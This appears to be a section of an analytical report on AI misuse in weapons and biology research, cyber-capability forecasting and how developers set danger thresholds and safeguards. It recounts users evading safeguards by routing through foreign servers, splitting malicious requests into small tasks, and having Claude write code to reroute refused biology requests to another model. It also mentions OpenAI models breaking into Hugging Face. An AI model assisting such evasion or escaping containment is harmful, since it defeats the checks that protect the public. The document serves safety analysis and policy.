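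In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of theft through hotel Wi-Fi networks, which gives the hacking case some outside support but doesn't confirm how much Claude contributed.

### Five biology cases

The biology cases are harder to judge because the research was dual-use.

| Research | Claude's part | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus: how it spreads and evades immunity | Edited research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
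| Bird flu: how it adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data | Confined the work to weaker models |
| The smallpox family of viruses: how they disable immune defences | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | None, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Animal venoms: a catalogue, and software for optimising the molecules | Helped develop both | Few blocks |
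| Toxins: redesign by computer for a national programme | Helped with the research and wrote progress reports | Few blocks |

The stated purpose of the venom research was to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in the progress reports. That looks suspicious, although scientists may also have commercial or legal reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, according to The Next Web. He found it concerning that a military institution was trying to enhance a virus.

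The case of the bird flu researcher shows most clearly what a safeguard can do. The researcher used a US server to reach Claude from an unsupported country and exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. The research concerned how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Roughly half of the people with confirmed infections have died, but the viruses don't yet spread efficiently between people. Knowing how that could change would help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help somebody create a dangerous strain. The research plan included engineering viruses with such changes.

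Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after the company retired that model, on Haiku 4.5. Neither model can do expert-level biology research. Anthropic judged that the project was at a very early stage and that Claude's help was mainly clerical. It thought a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

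"Clerical" may understate the help, since the researcher also asked Claude to interpret experiments and help decide which ones to prioritise. A weak model may do that badly, but Anthropic could not observe how the project would have gone without the model's help. The claim that stronger Claude models would have helped the researcher more is easier to accept, because it agrees with the tests of those models.

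The same safeguard would protect less if the weakest available models became good enough to do expert work. Users can also switch to another company's model. The developer of the chikungunya platform set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the developer regained access within days, and Claude then wrote much of the code for rerouting biology requests. The developer had described the task to Claude as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

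By design, the biology classifier blocked little of the venom and toxin work. It is mainly meant to stop novices, and these users were specialists studying new molecules. A stricter classifier would also have blocked scientists looking for painkillers.

Anthropic thinks the five cases show that researchers connected with hostile states regularly evade its access controls, and the sweep that found 35 research efforts in 30 days supports this. It doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

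### Skilled people who wanted more labour

In all four weapons projects, the users were already experts in their field and used Claude mainly for its labour. Anthropic presents its simulated drone tests as explaining why such people find models useful. The tests resemble the real projects in one respect, which is that the model wrote code, ran it in simulation and revised it. But the model in the drone tests worked alone, while the Yemen group had human engineers, several copies of Claude and a real rocket to launch, so the test scores are only a rough guide to what such a group can do.

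Other developers have found a similar pattern in other fields. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that people mostly fitted AI into their existing workflows. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they typically combined AI with older tools and sometimes used different models for different steps. A developer that sees only its own model's share of the work may therefore underestimate what the whole project can achieve.

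The Google case closest to weapons work involved a North Korean government-backed group that usually poses as recruiters to target defence companies. The group used Google's Gemini to profile high-value targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The underlying report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), found that AI had made hackers more productive at research, deception and writing malicious software. These findings make the general pattern in Anthropic's weapons cases more believable, though they don't confirm the cases themselves.

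The cases also include kinds of help that the published tests mostly miss. The drone tests measure whether software hits a target, and biology tests cover pathogens and laboratory work. Neither measures how well a model finds a supplier for an export-controlled sensor or improves a weapons proposal over many drafts. A model could be very useful for both tasks without knowing any secrets, and each of its answers would look harmless if graded separately.

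Refusal tests have the same weakness. In a surveillance case involving Iranian malware, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller tasks. A tester who tried only the openly malicious requests would have recorded a 90% refusal rate and expected far more protection than Anthropic got. A better test would give the model a whole project in ordinary-looking pieces and measure how much of the project it completed.

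None of the six weapons cases involves a novice. Novices may still get too little help from a model to build anything. But the report covers only the most notable cases, so it may have left out novices' failed attempts, and some novices may have used other models. The cases are therefore better evidence that skilled groups want this help than that novices can't use it.

### How much the model mattered

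None of the weapons or biology cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, so the recorded projects used models that are less capable overall. Their absence from the cases isn't strong evidence that the Fable and Mythos models are safe, because the general public has no access to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Opus 5 is less capable overall than the two Mythos models, but it beat both at hitting a vehicle in simulation. Anthropic names the model families involved in its misuse cases (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) but not the version each weapons group used, so outsiders can't match a project with a test score. The drone-swarm team began in May 2026, before Opus 5 was released in July, so it must have started with an older model. If the team found that model useful, then a model that scores low compared with the newest ones may still be useful for weapons work.

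We can't tell from the cases how much time or money the users saved, because nobody knows how the same people would have done without Claude. The Yemen group might have adapted its autopilot more slowly by hand, or used a downloaded model and got worse code. In the torpedo case, Claude probably saved the user a lot of writing, but a manufacturer with a serious product could have paid people to write the proposal.

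The users' persistence is some evidence that they valued the help. They evaded regional blocks and kept trying after refusals, and the Yemen group returned within hours of a failed launch. But Reis pointed out to The National that people lose almost nothing by experimenting with these models. He also thinks AI can be especially powerful in influence operations, which don't face the physical limits of a weapons programme. The weapons cases fit that view, since Claude produced a lot of software and paperwork, but the one live launch Anthropic reports appears to have failed.

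## Estimating how soon the next danger level will be reached

Tests and misuse records describe models that already exist, but some safeguards take so long to prepare that work on them has to start before the model that requires them exists.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, the higher of the company's two danger levels. It released the model about four weeks later, on 3 September, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). A developer can wait if its safeguards aren't ready, because it chooses the release date.

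Governments and companies defending themselves against other people's models have no such choice, and they often act more slowly. The US government has a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, to keep dangerous sequences from people who would misuse them. An update was due in August 2025, and CSIS reports that it was still unfinished a year later. Testing today's models gives too little warning for safeguards that take this long to update, so somebody has to estimate what models will be able to do in a year or two. Cyberattacks are the best subject for such estimates, because testers have published results for several generations of models.

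### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines with nobody defending it. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

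Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, and AISI found that it was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version was also the first model to finish another network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. This suggests that Mythos Preview improved without getting a new name, and a forecaster who counts only new releases would miss such progress.

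AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results, published on 1 December 2026, don't show that the Astra models could break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and no security staff were watching. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems too easily. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same simulation, so these flaws probably don't fully explain why the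 Astra models did better.

Not every skill improved so much. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

### How fast task length doubles

AISI estimates the rate of progress from a collection of shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one piece of software. It labels each task with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

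In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either rate implied. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of software engineering. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But all three estimates measure a model's ability by how long its tasks take a human, so they could share the same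 errors. Models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete some that people find hard.

### The lead-time calculation

If the horizon doubles every D months, the time until it is k times as long as today is:

months = D × log₂(k)

A danger level at eight times today's horizon is three doublings away, which is 24 months at the slower rate and about 14 at the faster one. The table compares the time left before several danger levels with the 12 months it takes to build a safeguard. A negative number means the safeguard would be late.

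| Danger level, compared with today's horizon | Months away, doubling every 8 months | Months to spare | Months away, doubling every 4.7 months | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | −4 | 4.7 | −7.3 |
| 4 times | 16 | 4 | 9.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 times | 24 | 12 | 14.1 | 2.1 |
| 16 times | 32 | 20 | 18.8 | 6.8 |

A developer can also turn the formula round and work out when to start. If the safeguard takes L months, work has to begin when the horizon reaches this fraction of the danger level:

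starting point = 2^(−L/D)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to build, the developer has to start when models reach 35% of the danger level at the slower rate, or 17% at the faster one. If the danger level were a 40-hour task, those points would be tasks of 14 hours and 7 hours. If the safeguard takes only one month, the developer could wait until models reach 86% of the danger level, even at the faster rate. Developers therefore depend less on forecasts when safeguards are quicker to build.

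Small errors use up the spare time quickly. If today's true horizon is twice the measured one, one doubling has already happened, and about 9 months remain instead of 14. If the doubling time has fallen to 3 months (a figure chosen for illustration), three doublings also take 9 months. Either way, the 12-month safeguard would be ready about three months late. When starting early has few drawbacks, planning with the faster rate makes sense.

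The danger level is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has shown that a particular task length marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and can't show when models will reach any given threshold.

Network defenders can make a rougher version of the same estimate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cites AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that lag would end between January and March 2027. A company that learned of the Zero Energy result on 1 December and needed a year to replace its old systems would be too late. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises organisations to assume any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier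 is out of date.

### When the tasks run out

A time horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail, so testers can't find it without tasks that the model fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit on computation. Each model's true horizon could therefore be 12 hours or far longer.

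Six tasks are also too few to establish 80% reliability. Suppose a model can solve only 80% of the eight-hour tasks that AISI might have written. It would still have a 26% chance of being able to solve all six that AISI wrote.

To continue the series, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and the newest models gain the most from the extra tokens. The lower limit therefore understates newer models' ability more than older models', which may make progress look slower than it is. In later work, listed on its blog, AISI found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

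Results from a harder test can't simply be added to the trend from an older one. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. This shows that Astra is better, but not how close Sol came to succeeding or how much harder a network Astra could break into. The Last Ones was more useful for forecasting because it counts the steps a model completes. Opus 4.6 got halfway through before any model had finished, which gave some warning that one might soon do so.

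When models pass every run, testers can still compare the time and cost of those runs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But a model that does the same task faster can't necessarily do a harder one, so testers still need new tasks. They also need to run some older models on the new tasks to connect the new scores to the old trend.

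### How earlier forecasts fared

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as now seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". This lack of evidence is a reason not to plan for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue.

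Even an ordinary revision to the estimated doubling time can move a deadline by many months. In November 2025, a planner using AISI's 8-month doubling time would have expected an eightfold increase by November 2027. The 4.7-month estimate that came three months later would have moved that date up to January 2027.

Forecasters have made a bigger mistake about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that a model would first match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. When the institute checked with SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The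 institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the levels, which was giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. Taken literally, these answers imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after o3 had reached that level, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The surveys' wording also differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that forecasters' answers about a hypothetical test result are a poor guide to how worried they will be when it happens.

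Forecasters made the opposite error about the laboratory trial described earlier, where far fewer novices with models finished the core tasks than they had expected. So forecasters expected high test scores too late and practical help too soon. Two surveys are too few for a general rule, but they are a good reason to forecast test scores and practical help separately. A forecast that a model will pass a virology test next year shouldn't be treated as a forecast that novices will then be able to make a weapon.

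The experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The late US update concerns this kind of screening. Much of the protection that the experts counted on was therefore still unfinished more than a year after o3 reached the level they had not expected until after 2030.

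### Weapons that need more than a computer

CSIS gives two reasons why models have improved faster at cyberattacks than in other dangerous fields. Cyberattacks take place entirely on computers, which models can use directly, and developers can easily check whether code works, so they can train models heavily on coding. Biological and nuclear weapons also need materials and facilities that a model can't supply.

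Research on viruses that infect bacteria shows how much physical work can remain after AI has designed the genomes. CSIS reports that in August 2026, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for these viruses, then had to make and test nearly 300 to get 16 that worked. The researchers were experts with a laboratory, and they would still have had to do this testing with a faster model.

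The time needed for building and field testing limits how much better models can shorten a project. Suppose an engineering project takes 24 months, of which 8 are computer work and 16 are building and field testing. If better models halve the computer work three times, it falls from 8 months to 1, but the whole project still takes 17 months, a saving of only 29%. Better simulations might also reduce the number of field tests, which would increase the saving.

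Test scores in biology haven't followed the cyber trend either. Claude models' scores on the current version of the Virology Capabilities Test hardly changed between June and September 2026. This is only weak evidence that the ability itself has stopped growing, because the test covers a narrow set of problems. AISI's doubling times don't apply to these scores, since a percentage can't keep doubling.

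The cyber trend is more relevant to people who already have a factory and a test range. The weapons developers in Anthropic's misuse cases mostly wanted software, and that part of their work resembles AISI's tasks. Claude's success rate in Holder's small test of drone-control problems also rose quickly. For a group that has working hardware and lacks only the code to guide it, planning with the faster doubling time is safer.

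## Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

Forecasts help a developer choose when to start preparing safeguards. Once the model exists, the developer has to decide whether it has crossed the danger threshold, and the answer depends partly on how the developer worded that threshold.

Most developers' thresholds are part of what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. He calls the ability a tripwire, and wants each one to be clear enough for testers to design a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test they could in principle run. For a weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Active Site's laboratory trial is probably the closest published example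 of a limit eval. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper ones, chosen so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed commitments of this kind, with little explanation of how they had chosen the thresholds. Karnofsky didn't fault them for this, because he thought that doing thorough research first could have taken years, while models kept improving.

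### How the developers word their weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) get and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

The CB-2 threshold covers new weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take the specialist's place all the way from designing the weapon to using it.

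OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one "critical capability level" for all CBRN weapons and another for cyberattacks.

| Threshold | User | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Catastrophe from a known chemical or biological weapon | Tools of 2023, according to a 2025 report |
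| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | New weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Novice with basic relevant training | Known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | An expert, or no human at all if the model can run the equipment | Highly dangerous new threat, or any regulated one that the model makes alone | Tools of 2021, as a general rule |
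| Google DeepMind, CBRN | People or groups with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

All these baselines are fixed, so a model can't pass just because it is only slightly better than its predecessor. The choice of year probably matters little, since GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, gave no significant help in OpenAI's study. The differences in user and harm matter more. Google DeepMind's level covers a lone novice and a modestly funded group together, while Anthropic and OpenAI separate novices from experts. Google DeepMind's level also depends on an estimate of expected harm, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Two companies could therefore test the same model and reach different verdicts.

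Only Google DeepMind's threshold includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI moved them to a list of research topics in April 2025, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons requires access to classified information. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. This leaves a gap, because radiological attacks were the one area where a model crossed the threshold in Amazon's study with participants.

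None of the three companies has a threshold for conventional weapons. Anthropic comes closest, because its threshold for models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams mentions "weapons development" as an example. For now, though, it tests only whether models can automate AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and help with one guided rocket would fall far short of that.

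So the drone tests and missile projects described earlier may lead a developer to block requests or ban accounts, but they can't put a model over any of these thresholds. That is reasonable for a single rocket, but harder to defend if a model helps many groups build accurate weapons, because their attacks could together kill thousands of people even if no single attack is large enough to count.

### From test results to a decision

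OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

The testers then have to allow for the possibility that an attacker will get more out of the model than they did. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software it has, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This caution is justified, since some of Anthropic's early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, as the company admits in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

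A developer also needs a margin below the danger level, because models may improve before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before then. The formula used for cyber forecasts gives a rough size for this margin. If assessments are six months apart and the ability doubles every 4.7 months, the alert has to come at 41% of the danger level. If the ability doubles every eight months, the alert can come at 59%. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because its methods couldn't predict margins with confidence.

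Senior executives make the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The last step is to publish the decision. For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of all its public models. It can remove sensitive passages from the risk report but must disclose that it has done so.

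### When a developer can't rule out danger

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and began to require a positive case that each model was far enough below every threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the model gets the stronger safeguards, even without proof that it is dangerous.

The argument for this rule is that an unnecessary safeguard annoys some users and costs money, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. If, for illustration, a missing safeguard does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the developer should add the safeguard as soon as it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold. Few tests are conclusive enough to bring the developer's estimate below 1%.

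The drawback is that the verdict becomes less informative. "We can't rule it out" may describe a model that is almost certainly dangerous, or one that is probably safe but hard to test. The second kind becomes more common as the tests become too easy for the models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The biology tests have the same problem now that models outscore the experts. If developers followed the rule strictly and didn't write harder tests, every strong model would eventually count as having crossed every threshold.

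### Claude from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave the model stronger protections without having decided that the model needed them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company treated a model as over the threshold unless it had ruled this out. The report also describes the danger of AI helping individuals get CBRN weapons as uncertain and "not yet empirically established".

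Anthropic's verdict was firmer by September 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The threshold had become stricter since 2025, so a looser definition can't explain the firmer verdict. The 2025 threshold required only significant help with obtaining, producing or deploying any CBRN weapon. CB-1 leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, requires help with both getting and using the weapon, and applies only to weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Any model that reaches CB-1 would therefore have reached the old threshold too.

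The history of CB-2 is less reassuring. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, much like one of Karnofsky's tripwires. By early 2026, the equivalent threshold referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed it again, so that a model now has to be able to replace a world-leading specialist to cross it. The company calls this change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

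The new wording seems to raise the threshold. A model that saved an expert team a year of work without replacing a specialist might have met the earlier wording, but it wouldn't meet the new one. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 even though biologists thought it would save an expert meaningful time. That saving might have counted for more under the earlier wording.

Anthropic says it changed the wording because the new version describes the feared scenario better. The new wording is also easier to test, because testers can compare a model directly with specialists. The verdict may make little practical difference for now, because Anthropic already restricts many dual-use biology questions and plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request for a model that reaches CB-2.

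### OpenAI's cyber level from High to Critical

In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber ability for the first time, as a precaution. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

A model counts as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

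GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, it also paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI took both steps partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face, which raised separate doubts about how well OpenAI could contain its models.

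OpenAI reached a firm verdict on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, after more tests, the company believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then, OpenAI had been tightening its controls for more than three weeks. If it had waited for the verdict, Astra would have spent that time under weaker controls.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users the model's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

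Outside evidence suggests the verdict may have been cautious too. Irregular found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and OpenAI's threshold refers to "hardened" systems, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

Whether OpenAI followed its own rules is harder to judge. In 2025, it wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, and that it expected to update its framework before any model got there. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached Critical, OpenAI was still planning the update. It released Astra 16 days later. OpenAI described many stronger controls and may have settled on a standard internally, but outsiders can't check whether Astra's safeguards meet a standard they haven't seen.

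### When a rival releases a similar model

The developers use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they let rivals' models influence what they do about it.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind doesn't set these conditions, but it takes other public models into account whenever it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar one is already available with few protections.

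Anthropic allows a similar argument, but makes it harder to use. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

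These clauses have a sensible purpose, because blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. However, a second dangerous model can still add risk.

The larger objection is that the safeguards at each threshold start to depend on what competitors do. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two careful companies are at 8 when a third releases an equally capable model at 3. Under OpenAI's rule, each careful company could drop to just above 3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise. Neither could go lower, because each has to stay above the weakest rival, but that rival would have set the standard for both. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make a model any less dangerous. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, uses similar reasoning ("Reality does not grade on a curve") to criticise OpenAI even for practices that other labs share.

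Anthropic and OpenAI both recently tightened their safeguards as their models improved. These cases do not show what either company would do if it were losing customers because of strict safeguards.

Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low. That promise didn't depend on what anyone else did. In February 2026, the company announced a complete rewrite that separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026).

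The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has that lead. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Neither would apply to a model that reached CB-2 without crossing that threshold. Anthropic previously promised to pause over weapons risks. It now plans to apply its weapons safeguards whatever its rivals do, and says it would strongly consider a pause in cases outside the two commitments.

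Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. This is a real problem, and a promise that the company would break under pressure might be worth less than an honest conditional one. But the argument relies on a prediction about a situation that Anthropic itself wrote "has not yet arisen". The new promise also puts much less pressure on Anthropic to finish its safeguards on time than the old one did.

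### Who checks the verdict

In all these cases, the company that profits from releasing a model also decides whether it is too dangerous to release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of OpenAI's tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another commentary, welcomes some of the latest changes but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

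Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They get an almost complete copy of the risk report and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. This review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reaching CB-2 is not enough by itself to trigger either the review or the promise to pause. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its verdicts were right.

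OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. AISI and Irregular both tested Astra, which gives outsiders some independent evidence of its ability, but OpenAI decided which level that ability reached. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 on LessWrong examined such a verdict, but it had to rely on Anthropic's own account of the tests.

Developers have some advantages as judges. They can test a version without safeguards for as long as they like, and they know how they trained it. OpenAI also showed with Astra that a company will sometimes announce a verdict that delays its own work, although calling a model critically powerful is also useful advertising. A company has more to gain from finding that its model is below a threshold, because it then avoids the extra safeguards. Outside review would therefore be most valuable for verdicts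 like Anthropic's on CB-2, where the company reworded the threshold and then relied on a small number of experts to conclude that its models had not reached it.

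## Matching safeguards to each release

Once a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it still has to control what the model answers and notice when somebody gets past the controls. Anthropic told US government auditors that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It therefore uses several layers of safeguards, which catch different kinds of misuse.

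### What each layer can catch

As the first layer, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. This works best when a request is openly harmful, and less well when the user hides the purpose or breaks the job into small tasks.

The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate system that checks the request and the answer but takes no part in the conversation. A user who has persuaded the model to help must still get both past it. A classifier mostly recognises subjects rather than intentions. Anthropic's biology classifier could block the chikungunya grant application without anyone knowing whether the scientists meant harm, but it does nothing about subjects its designers left out.

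Account checks use information about who is asking and from where, so they can catch misuse even when every message looks harmless. One account in Anthropic's biology cases had a randomly generated email address, and its logins came through servers that a network of banned accounts had also used. It exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days because it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. These checks do little to stop somebody with a clean record and a local address. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, told the auditors that it considers paid US accounts less risky than free or foreign ones, but an attacker who lives in the United States can open a paid account.

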